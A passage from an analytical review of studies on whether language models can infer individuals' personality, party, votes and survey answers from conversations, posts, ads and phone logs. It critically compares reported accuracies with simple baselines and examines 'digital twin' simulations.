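*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) also used elicited text but reported much weaker results. The text came from transcripts of interviews with 518 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 rated the five traits directly and also predicted each person's answers to the BFI-10, a ten-item questionnaire. The highest correlation was 0.25 for a trait (conscientiousness) and 0.27 for a single item ("tends to be lazy"). Several correlations were negative, and asking the models to reason step by step did not help. GPT-4o mini gave almost the same scores when run repeatedly on the same interviews, so consistent scores were not evidence of accuracy.

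A shortage of text can't explain this, because the interviews averaged almost 3,000 words, more than a person's combined diaries in the other study. The noisy questionnaire can't explain correlations near zero either. In a follow-up on the same interviews, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) tried three of the routes from the previous section. The table gives correlations with self-reports.

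| Trait | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | Embeddings and regression | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09, −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.39, 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.42, 0.40 |

The transcripts contain information that predicts conscientiousness scores, but the prompted model missed it. The follow-up paper suggests that zero-shot models may work better on free narratives, like those Wright and colleagues collected, than on semi-structured interviews. It also argues that models need training to connect language with questionnaire scores.

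The high correlations could reflect which study each person was in. The 518 people came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. The interview questions differed between studies. If the groups also differed in average conscientiousness, a fine-tuned model could get a high correlation just by recognizing firefighters, much as the models that read children's essays detected the children's sex and ability.

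A regression on a smaller embedding model did no better after training on 414 interviews than on 82 (the average correlations were 0.27 and 0.31), as one might expect if it were mostly learning to tell five groups apart. The paper suggests that untuned settings may be partly responsible. Correlations within each group would help settle this, but the test set had only about 104 people, too few to split into five groups. Until someone runs that test on more people, the 0.72 result is weak evidence that a model can tell apart people in the same group, such as two firefighters.

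### Chat histories and old posts

In Peters and colleagues' experiment, the assistant inferred personality from 15 messages with a correlation of only 0.117, but a real user may leave hundreds of messages. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected the ChatGPT histories of 668 people, about 93 chats per person. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three classes on each trait. It beat random guessing in several cases, but not all.

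The study's highlighted example is extraversion, for which accuracy was 44% above the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. This is a relative gain, not one of 44 percentage points. If the three classes were the same size, guessing would be right 33% of the time and the model 48%. That would be a respectable result, about what a correlation a little under 0.5 would produce. But it applies to one trait in one type of chat, and people who use ChatGPT only for spreadsheets would provide much less evidence of their personality. On the other hand, RoBERTa-base is a tiny model by current standards, so the study probably understates how much someone could extract from these histories.

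Language models' estimates of personality from Facebook posts correlate modestly with questionnaire scores. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reports an average correlation of 0.29 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Marengo and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of posts from 1,214 Italians, most of them under 26, and combined the two models' scores. After correcting for measurement error in the questionnaire, they found correlations from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. Regressions on word counts had achieved higher correlations a decade earlier, but they needed training data from tens of thousands of users with known personality scores.

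The models also rated some traits too high or too low on average, an error that correlations don't measure. Marengo and colleagues' two models rated people as less agreeable and less conscientious than they rated themselves, whereas the models that read the American interviews tended to rate people too high on both traits. A correction that works in one setting could therefore increase the error in another.

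Di Cursi and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by comparing models' errors with two baselines that used no information about the user. They had GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral read Facebook users' posts and answer the BFI-2 personality questionnaire as those users. One baseline was based on how people in general tend to score, and the other was the same model's answers without any posts. Reading the posts did not consistently reduce the error, and neither did reading more of them. All the models were more accurate for people near the middle of a trait. For people at the extremes, they often predicted scores close to the middle, or did well at one end and badly at the other.

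This doesn't necessarily contradict the correlations of around 0.3. Suppose that actual scores have a standard deviation of 1, and that a model's predictions have the right average, a standard deviation of s, and a correlation of r with the actual scores. The average squared error is then

1 + s² − 2rs.

Predicting the population average for everyone gives an error of 1, so the model is more accurate only if s, the spread of its predictions relative to that of real scores, is less than 2r. At r = 0.30, a model whose predictions varied three quarters as much as real scores would have an error of 1.11, which is worse than predicting the average, even though it ranked people better than chance.

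A good predictor with little information should pull its predictions somewhat toward the average. Squared error is smallest when the standard deviation of the predictions is r times that of the actual scores, where r is the correlation between the two. People who score z standard deviations from average then get predictions averaging r²z. At r = 0.40, people two standard deviations above average in extraversion would get predictions averaging 0.32 standard deviations above it. A model that does well at one end of the scale and badly at the other has a different problem, because it probably leans toward high or low answers regardless of whom it is describing.

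Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each user's real trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 was best at turning these scores into consistent questionnaire answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. For GPT-4, at least, inferring traits from the posts was therefore the harder step. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, so a current model might infer more from the same posts.

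### A model with a separate scoring head

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to having chat models write down a rating. Developers train these models to give answers that people approve of. According to the paper, when the models rate people, they inflate socially desirable traits, give people similar scores, and change those scores when someone rewords the prompt or reorders the evidence.

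Their own model, Chiron, released in November 2026, computes trait scores from a language model's hidden state instead of writing a rating. The hidden state is a long list of numbers that the model builds up as it reads a text and normally uses to choose the next word. Chiron passes the hidden state at the end of a person's record to a small added component, the scoring head. In outline, the head centers the numbers and compares them with a direction for each trait, using the same cosine measure as retrieval. The trait score is this cosine, which lies between −1 and 1. The researchers trained the head and the language model together on questionnaire scores for 109 traits and states, using both real people and synthetic records.

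Across five datasets, Chiron's scores correlated with self-reports at 0.390 on average, compared with 0.320 to 0.353 for leading general models. The average covers nine measures, including anxiety and depression as well as the Big Five. The improvement is modest, equivalent to ranking about 63% of pairs of people correctly instead of 60% to 62%. Chiron was trained on people with known scores, while the general models had no such training for the task, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from Chiron's scoring head.

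### Phone logs

Researchers can get similar accuracy without reading anything a person wrote. In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Stachl and colleagues (2020) logged how 624 volunteers used their phones for 30 days. The roughly 25 million events covered calls and messages, music, apps, movement, overall phone use, and activity by day and night. Conventional machine-learning models, not language models, predicted the Big Five with a median correlation of 0.37, and the narrower facets that make up each trait with a median of 0.40. *Know Yourself* later applied the same idea to lifelogs, continuous records of a person's daily activities and their context.

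These figures are close to the better results from text, although the studies used different people and questionnaires. Phone logs have the advantage of covering people who rarely post. But because the logs already record behavior, last month's calls are a better starting point for predicting next month's than an extraversion score derived from them.

### From a trait to an act

Much of the interest in personality scores comes from the hope that they will predict what people do. Suppose a score from someone's posts correlates with extraversion at 0.40, and extraversion correlates at 0.30 with the number of parties a person goes to in a month. If the posts have no connection with party-going except through extraversion, then the posts predict party-going at

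0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12.

This follows from the formula for a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two things after allowing for a third. For the text score T, the trait P and the act A, it is

(r_TA − r_TP × r_PA) / √((1 − r_TP²)(1 − r_PA²)).

If nothing else links the text and the act, their partial correlation is zero, so its numerator is zero and r_TA equals the product of the other two correlations. Predictions that correlate at 0.12 with the outcome rank 54% of pairs correctly and reduce the typical error by less than 1%.

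Unless we assume that nothing else links the text and the act, correlations of 0.40 and 0.30 are compatible with any correlation between the two from −0.75 to 0.99.

The product is too low when the text contains direct evidence about the act. A month of posts might mention three party invitations, which a model can use to predict party attendance without estimating extraversion. Chatbot job interviews may be another example. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, language models' scores of the interviews helped somewhat to predict work-related outcomes even after the researchers controlled for self-reported personality. Age can also link text to behavior, since younger people may both write differently and go to more parties.

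Errors in the questionnaire also make the product too low, because they weaken both of the correlations being multiplied. If 70% of the variation in questionnaire scores reflects the trait itself, and the text and the act are linked only through that trait, the correlation between them is 0.12 / 0.70, or about 0.17.

The product is too high when the link between trait and act is measured by asking people about both. Someone who describes himself as rude on a personality test may also describe himself as rude online, whatever he posts. In *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced than expected*, Hedrih (2026) reports on a study in which people who scored high on "dark" traits, such as narcissism, said they were more uncivil online. The researchers then examined 57,000 of the participants' Reddit comments and found no measurable link between these traits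 and how toxic the comments were, so even a perfect measure of the traits would not have helped predict who wrote the toxic ones.

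## Predicting political views and votes

Researchers have tried to predict which party a person favors, what she thinks about a particular issue, whether she will vote, and whether she will switch parties. These are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to predict, and there is less evidence on the harder ones. The last two are forecasts of what a person will do at the next election, whereas estimating her party from old posts is an inference about a preference she already has.

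### Party, with and without political talk

The party of people who post about politics is easy to infer, because many of them come close to stating it. By 2012, several studies had reported accuracies above 90% for Twitter users. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, suspected that these studies had tested their models on unusually political people.

Researchers collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each member of three groups of Americans: 397 politicians, 1,837 users whose profiles declared a party or leaning, and 262 ordinary users who mentioned politics but declared neither. A standard classifier, trained and tested separately on each group, correctly identified the political leaning of 91% of the politicians, 84% of the self-declared partisans and 68% of the ordinary users. Guessing "Democrat" for every ordinary user would have been right 60%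 of the time, since 157 of the 262 were Democrats.

Even the 262 were probably easier to classify than most people on Twitter. The study started with 10,000 users, most of whom never tweeted about politics. Five paid readers judged each remaining user's party from up to ten political tweets, and the study kept only users on whom at least three readers agreed. The labels are therefore readers' impressions, and the sample leaves out people whose tweets gave mixed signals.

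The groups also used different language. The hashtag #obamacare was the fifth most common among politicians but ranked 4,113th among ordinary users. When Cohen and Ruths trained a classifier on one group and tested it on another, its accuracy was between 54% and 72%. (The paper's introduction gives 11% for one of these tests, but its own table contradicts that.)

Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, got better labels by paying Twitter users to complete a survey, in which 3,539 of them placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. For comparison, the researchers also labelled 13,651 users as earlier studies had, by whether they followed four prominent politicians on one side and none on the other.

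| Groups the model had to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| Followers of conservative and of liberal politicians | 0.891 |
| Very conservative and very liberal | 0.785 |
| Conservative and liberal | 0.662 |
| Moderately conservative and moderately liberal | 0.581 |

These figures come from a model that counted words in 500 clusters of related terms. A model that counted only 234 political terms did better on the followers (0.972) but hardly better on the two moderate groups (0.590). The moderates used few of these terms, which made up 0.42% of the moderate conservatives' words and 0.46% of the moderate liberals', compared with 0.76% at either extreme and between 2.6% and 3% among the followers. A model that had to choose among all seven positions was right for 27.6% of users, while always choosing the most common position would have been right for 19.6%.

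### Language models on Debate.org and Reddit

Language models can predict political views without training on labelled tweets, which avoids the problem of training on one kind of user and testing on another. Their predictions still depend on clues in the text. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B could tell Republicans from Democrats in conversations about topics other than politics.

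The first sample was 3,511 users of Debate.org, a debating site, who had stated their party. The second was about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had been popular in either a conservative or a Democratic forum. The researchers left out everything these users wrote in those two forums. The models guessed a party from each text and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each user's predicted party was based on the most confident guesses about their texts.

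The table shows GPT-4o's macro F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for Republicans and Democrats. Random guessing scores 0.5 here. Because the two groups were about equal in size, macro F1 is usually close to the share of users classified correctly.

| Text that GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Political topics | 0.750 | 0.829 |
| All other topics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| Other topics, after a filter for political text | 0.670 | 0.722 |

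The last row covers only the half of the users whom the researchers had not used to build the filter.

On Reddit, the "other topics" still contained plenty of politics. GPT-4o had sorted the forums by their descriptions, and it put MarchAgainstNazis under society and Jordan_Peterson_Memes under humor. The filter was meant to catch political text in such forums, but it was not very good at recognizing politics on Reddit (macro F1 of 0.67). The score for nonpolitical conversation is therefore probably below 0.722. On Debate.org, arguments about religion predicted a user's party almost as well as arguments about politics did (0.742), while arguments about sports, music and fashion predicted it much less well.

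Lee and colleagues report that GPT-4o consistently outperformed conventional classifiers on Reddit, but the gap was small on nonpolitical topics. When each method took the majority of its guesses about a user, GPT-4o scored 0.642 and the best classifier 0.619. Weighting the guesses by confidence raised GPT-4o's score to 0.693. The researchers did not weight the classifiers' guesses because, they said, these models don't produce confidence scores. But one of the classifiers was logistic regression, which produces a probability for every text, so some of GPT-4o's advantage may come from the weighting. Its lead was much larger on political topics (0.776 to 0.661, without weighting).

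Everyone in both samples had a clear political side and had signalled it in public. The 2017 models did much worse on moderates, so these scores are probably too high for the general population. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might pick up subtler clues.

### The advertisements a person sees

Platforms show ads even to people who never post, and choose them partly by predicting what each user will respond to. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested whether a language model could predict a person's party from these ads alone. A browser plug-in recorded 435,314 ads that Facebook showed to 891 Australian volunteers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each ad, profiled the user from each browsing session, and then combined its notes on all of that person's sessions.

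Gemini correctly identified the party preference of 39.9% of users, choosing among Labor, the Liberal–National Coalition, the Greens, another party and no party. Adding background on Australia to the prompt raised this to 41.6%. The paper describes these results as dramatically better than its baselines, one of which was to predict the most common party for everyone. That baseline scored only 3.14%, exactly the share of volunteers who preferred the Coalition, so it evidently guessed the Coalition every time. Guessing Labor every time would have been right for 37.2% of users, so the ads improved accuracy by only about three to four percentage points.

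The ads carry some information about party. Gemini's macro F1 was 0.24 to 0.26, compared with 0.11 for always guessing Labor. It was far better at inferring sex, which it got right for about three quarters of users. In a smaller test on 100 single sessions, human judges and GPT-5, a newer model than the one in the main test, each identified the party 25% of the time.

### From party to a single issue

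A person's party is a good guide to her opinion on an issue only if the party's supporters mostly agree about it. Suppose that two parties take opposite sides on an issue, that 80% of each party's supporters agree with their party, and that a model infers party correctly for 70% of people. If party is the model's only clue, it gets the opinion right for

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 62%

of people. If only 60% of supporters agree with their party, this falls to 54%, barely better than a coin toss.

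*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models predicted survey answers from profiles that included the person's party. The models were right more than 60% of the time on questions closely tied to party, such as how well the government was performing, and 40% to 60% of the time on questions about political participation and the economic outlook.

The language models did worst on questions with answers from 0 to 10, partly because an exact match is harder on a longer scale. But the longer scale can't fully explain their result on a question about sovereignty. They were right 23.3% of the time, while a random forest, a conventional machine-learning method, was right 56.1% of the time, so the answers were fairly predictable.

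### Individual votes from survey profiles

Because ballots are secret, studies of how individuals vote usually rely on survey answers. The profile given to the model usually comes from the same survey, so these studies test how well a model predicts votes from a tidy list of facts rather than from a digital trace.

*Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) used interviews conducted after Germany's 2017 election. Each respondent's profile included demographics, religiosity, left-right position, views on immigration and income inequality, and party identification (the party a person generally feels close to). The models had to choose among eight outcomes: six named parties, any smaller party, and not voting.

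Small Llama models fine-tuned on 80% of the respondents did about as well as conventional classifiers trained on the same people. Both clearly beat GPT-4o, which had seen no examples. The fine-tuned models had an advantage when data were scarcer, for instance when the researchers trained them only on students or only on residents of Thuringia. The best macro F1 in these tests was still often below 0.6.

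Party identification was the most useful item in the profile. When Holtdirk and colleagues shuffled it among respondents, the accuracy of a logistic regression fell by about 31 percentage points, roughly four times the drop from shuffling age, the next most important item. Most respondents had voted for the party they identified with, so an obvious baseline is to predict that everyone does. Another is to predict that everyone repeats their previous vote. The study tested neither baseline, so its results don't show how much a language model would add to either one.

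Removing party identification from the profiles made every method perform worse, especially the models without training examples. Without it, GPT-4o predicted too many votes for the far-right AfD and the far-left Die Linke. The survey asked about party identification after the election, so some people may have adjusted their answer to match their vote.

Other work on simulated voters tests only the totals. As Holtdirk and colleagues point out, a well-known 2023 study, in which GPT-3 closely reproduced American voting patterns from people's backgrounds, deliberately did not check individual predictions. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, took the same approach to the 2021 Czech election. They gave four OpenAI models ten facts about each of 3,880 survey respondents, such as age, district, income and interest in politics, but not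 party identification. For each person i, the model estimated the chance of voting and the chance of choosing each party p if the person voted. The person then contributed

w = P(p | i) × P(voted | i)

votes to party p. The resulting vote shares were close to the official ones, but Neruda and colleagues say explicitly that they do not assume the individual predictions are accurate. They also cite research on ANO, a large populist party, which found that political cynicism predicts support for it better than standard background facts do. A model that sees only those facts will therefore struggle to pick out ANO's voters, even if it gets the party's total right.

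### Whether a person will vote

The same two studies suggest that language models predict poorly who won't vote. In the German test, GPT-4o rarely predicted that anyone would not vote. In the Czech test, GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of the four models, gave 61% of respondents exactly zero chance of voting. Ten background facts can't justify that much certainty about anyone. Because w was zero for those respondents, the model's simulated election result depended entirely on the other 39%.

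Past turnout is a natural starting point for predicting whether someone will vote. In the United States, public records show who voted in each election, though not for whom. In *Predicting Propensity to Vote with Machine Learning*, Pollard, Pollard and Streit (2021) used voting data from 2004 to 2018 and personal attributes to estimate how likely each person was to vote. Campaigns want such estimates to decide whom to contact. A model that reads people's posts would be useful for this only if it improved on predictions from their voting history.

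### Whether a person will change sides

Few people switch sides during a campaign, which makes those who do hard to predict. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) describes one of the largest election panels ever run, in which 345,858 Xbox users gave 750,148 interviews during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. The polls moved a good deal in that campaign, but individuals who had changed sides were hard to find.

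Suppose that 10% of voters switch parties between one election and the next. Predicting that everyone will repeat their last vote is then 90% accurate, although it misses every switcher. A model that predicts 85% of votes correctly would do worse than this rule.

*Finding Hidden Swing Voters in the 2022 Italian Elections Twitter Discourse* (2024) gives each user the political label of their online community in each period of the campaign, and counts users who moved between communities as swing voters. This detects a change in online behavior after it has happened, but the user's vote may not have changed. They might have joined a rival party's conversation to argue with its supporters.

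None of these studies forecasts a person's later vote or change of party from digital traces alone, and little or no published work seems to do so. A proper test would give the model only posts from before an election, check its predictions against how each person then voted, and compare its accuracy with that of assuming everyone repeats their last vote. It would also have to report how many party switchers the model identified and how many loyal voters it wrongly flagged as switchers.

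## Predicting a person's answers and choices

Guessing a vote from a survey profile is one case of a more general task. Researchers give a language model some of what a person has said about herself and ask it to predict other answers she gave, which they have held back. A model used this way is called a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

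Researchers usually build a twin by putting the person's interview transcript, questionnaire answers or posts into the prompt, telling the model to imitate that person, and adding the new question with its answer options. Alternatively, they first fine-tune the model on other people's records and answers, so that it learns which backgrounds go with which answers. In both cases, the prompt and training data must exclude the answers the model has to predict.

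### Two hours of interview

The best-known twins come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. (This is Joon Sung Park, not the Park of the 2014 Facebook study.) In the summer of 2024, an AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also completed a Big Five questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

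The first version of the paper reported that the twins were 85% accurate on the General Social Survey. This does not mean that they got 85% of the answers right. The figure is a normalized accuracy:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the twin gets right / share of answers the person repeats two weeks later.

Dividing adjusts for people misreading questions, changing their minds, or never having had much of an opinion. It seems unfair to expect a twin to match an answer that the person might not give again. In this sample, people repeated 79.5% of their answers.

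A November 2026 revision reran the twins on Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the original GPT-4o. The table gives the revision's results for 150 questions, with the normalized figures calculated from the averages.

| Source of the predictions | Answers right | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin given demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
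| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Twin given both | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A rule that gives everyone the same answer gets a normalized accuracy of 75%, so 85% is much less impressive than it sounds. A fairer measure is how far a twin gets from the most common answer toward the person's own consistency. The interview twin gets halfway:

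(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 50%.

The twin given both the interview and the survey gets 67% of the way, and the twin given only demographics gets 5%. So the interview adds a lot of information about individuals, while a demographic profile adds almost none beyond what people generally say.

Normalized accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose that a woman gives her usual answer to each yes-or-no question 90% of the time, at random. Her two sets of answers will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. A twin that always gives her usual answer will be right 90% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 90/82, or about 110%.

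Some of the interview twin's accuracy comes from answers that participants gave in their interviews. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely matched interview questions, but they estimate that the interviews still state the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and give some basis for inferring the answers to roughly another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

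The paper's personality results look far better than any in the earlier section on personality, with a correlation of 0.86 for the twins given both sources. But even the twins given only demographics reached 0.73. Both figures are high because, as Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, this study calculates correlations across questions within each person, whereas most studies calculate them across people for each question. Nearly everyone rates themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so the average person's profile resembles most people's profiles. For example, average scores of 4.00 for agreeableness, 3.93 for conscientiousness, 3.75 for openness, 2.87 for extraversion and 2.71 for neuroticism correlate at 0.82 with an invented person's scores of 4.2, 3.5, 3.9, 3.4 and 3.0, even though the averages contain no information about her.

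The average error is more informative here. On the five-point personality scale, it was 0.65 for demographic twins, the same as for predicting the sample average for everyone, and 0.47 for twins given both sources. When people retook the test, their answers differed from their original ones by an average of 0.30.

The extra information did not improve predictions in the economic games, where participants made choices about money rather than describing themselves. With each choice scaled from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.29 for twins given both sources. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own retest error was 0.21, so better predictions were possible.

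### Five hundred answers, then new questions

Park's interviews are not public, so other researchers can't check how closely they overlap with the test questions. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for building twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning, money and classic experiments about judgment, in sessions totalling almost two and a half hours per person. They built each twin from most of the answers and had it predict 88 others from the judgment experiments and a study of 40 purchase decisions.

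The twins scored 71.7% and the people's own retest 81.7%, for a normalized accuracy of about 88%. This is close to Park's figure, but "accuracy" has a different meaning here. For questions with more than two possible answers, it is

1 − |predicted answer − actual answer| / range of the scale.

The measure gives partial credit for wrong answers that are close. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her digital twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%. Random answers score 59.2%, or 72% after normalization.

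Peng and colleagues, who include most of the dataset's creators, then gave the twins a much harder test, inviting the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a particular job. Many of the questions were new, so their results could not have been in the model's training data. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with all of one person's earlier answers.

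| What the model had | Closeness to the person's answer | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A twin with a correlation of 0.197 ranks two people correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 55% for demographics alone. The improvement in closeness from 0.746 to 0.748 is too small to distinguish from chance.

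Closeness can stay the same while the ranking improves. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. On one real outcome of this kind, using full twins instead of demographic twins raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but closeness only from 0.892 to 0.907.

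The twins did not predict averages well either. For a typical outcome, their average answer differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about the error expected from asking ten randomly chosen people.

Using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, hardly helped. The best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. Those models are about a year old or more, and nobody seems to have repeated the 19 studies with the strongest models of late 2026. But the gap between these results and Park's probably has more to do with the questions than with the models. The General Social Survey twins could use answers to other questions from the same survey, and their interviews covered many of the same subjects. Knowing a person's need for cognition and attitude to green products helps less in predicting whether she will share a particular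 article. Park and colleagues say that it would not be worth interviewing people about fashion to predict exercise.

A person's earlier answers to the same kind of question do help with prediction. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. Given a smoker's profile and seven of the ratings, the best digital twins predicted the other three exactly 45% to 49% of the time, depending on what the smoker was rating. Models without those seven ratings were right at most 39% of the time. But always guessing each smoker's most common rating might have done about as well as the twins.

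### Models trained on other people's answers

Chiron, the model with a separate scoring head described earlier, also predicts individual answers. Ye and colleagues gave it part of each person's record and tested it on withheld questions from 29 "behavioural domains". Its mean accuracy was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Accuracy here counts only exact matches, so it is a stricter measure than how close a prediction is to the person's answer.

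Of the 29 domains, 23 are psychological questionnaires or attitude surveys. For example, the model might see a person's answers about family and work, then predict how justifiable she finds cheating on taxes. In five more, the model predicts labels attached to people's writing, such as a mental health condition, and in the last it predicts habits that another model extracted from blogs. "Behavior" here therefore mostly means questionnaire answers, and the results provide little evidence about whether models can predict actions, such as whether someone would actually cheat on her taxes.

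Unlike its competitors, Chiron was also trained on other people's answers in 25 of the domains. In those domains it scored 0.522, against 0.425 for the best general model. In the four domains left out of its prediction training, its lead shrank from about ten percentage points to two (0.391 against 0.370). Much of the advantage probably comes from learning how people tend to answer particular questionnaires, which has to be learned again for each new questionnaire.

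Centaur is a similar model that predicts choices in laboratory experiments. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychological experiments. In a typical task, a participant repeatedly chooses between two gambles, and the model predicts the next choice from a written record of the task so far. According to *Study*, a heise online press report, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the original Llama did.

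Centaur predicts choices, which are closer to actions than questionnaire answers are, but people make these choices in artificial tasks with fixed rules. The training data lack participants' ages and social backgrounds, so Centaur's information about a person comes almost entirely from her earlier choices in the experiment. Outside experts quoted by heise online praised the methods but said that the results do not yet carry over to complex everyday situations. One of them, Markus Langer, questioned whether an accuracy of 64% on some tasks counts as good. That depends on how well a simple baseline does on the same tasks. When Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the base model for their twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that its older base model or their own formatting may be the cause.

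### How many people a language model is worth

Because models like Chiron learn from other people's answers, a researcher has to decide whether to collect such answers or just prompt a general model. Gao and colleagues designed the equivalent sample size, introduced earlier, to help with this decision. Let e(LLM) be the language model's average error on some question, and e(N) the average error of an ordinary machine-learning model trained on N people's answers to it. The equivalent sample size is

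N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(LLM).

To estimate N*, Gao and colleagues split a survey into blocks of N people, train the ordinary model on one block, test it on everyone else, and average the results over the blocks. They repeat this with larger and larger N, which lowers the error, and N* is the size at which the ordinary model's error matches the language model's. An N* of 1 means a single real answer would be as useful as the language model. If the ordinary model's error never falls that far, N* is infinite, though they expect a flexible enough model to match the language model eventually.

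The researchers prompted models with descriptions of real participants in a long-running American household survey. In one example, the model had to predict whether a married 37-year-old man in Tennessee with one child and a manufacturing job owned his home. They estimated that the models were worth about 600 people for predicting homeownership and 20 for predicting hourly wages. They used static open-source models to be sure that the survey answers were not in the training data, so a stronger model might be worth more people.

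Park's results allow a similar rough comparison. Decision trees trained on about 840 other participants, using demographics and the rest of the survey, predicted 72.6% of General Social Survey answers correctly, compared with 69.3% for the Claude twins given survey answers. For this purpose, one of the strongest current models was therefore less useful than data from about 840 people. However, the twins did not need those people's answers, and when they were also given the interview, they were about as accurate as the trees, at 72.8%.

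### Forecasting an experiment without knowing its participants

Language models appear to be better at predicting the results of an experiment than the behavior of any one participant. The leading paper on this is *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). Park and colleagues cite it as evidence both that simulations can sometimes predict the results of interventions the model has not seen and that simulations exaggerate the size of effects.

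The target in that work is the average difference between two groups, one of which might read a message that the other does not. Suppose the message raises people's willingness to donate by d = 0.3 standard deviations, which would be a respectable effect. If half of the participants read it, then knowing who did so predicts individual answers with a correlation of

r = d / √(d² + 4) = 0.3 / √4.09 = 0.15.

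A model could therefore forecast the experiment's result perfectly and still reduce the typical error for one participant by only about 1%. The other differences between people mostly cancel out in the group averages, so the model can forecast the result without predicting them.

Park's study included five experiments. One set of twins was given only a short paragraph that each participant had written about herself. These twins were right 59.7% of the time on the General Social Survey, hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. But across the five experiments, the effects they predicted correlated with the real effects about as well as those predicted by the twins with full interviews and surveys (all the correlations were between 0.91 and 0.94). Five experiments are very few, but there is no sign in them that knowing the participants better helps to predict which effects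 will be large.

Ye and colleagues gave Chiron no information about individual participants. It simulated the people in 15 experiments it had not trained on and got the direction of the effect right in 90.5% of comparisons. The three leading general models were right in about 79% to 83%.

The general models were much worse at predicting the size of effects. Even Park's best-informed twins overestimated it by a median factor of 4.9, and the demographic twins by 8.2. One cause is that researchers measure an effect relative to the spread of answers within each group:

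d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation within groups.

If simulated people vary only a quarter as much as real ones, d is four times too large even when both averages are correct.

### Twins that are too alike

The most common complaint about twins is that their answers vary too little. In the 19 new studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave without personal information than to the person's own. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible answers, a full twin's answers differed on average by 0.132 from those of a twin given only demographics, by 0.175 from those of the model with no personal information, and by 0.252 from the actual person's. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographic stereotypes and make little use of the other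 information in the prompt.

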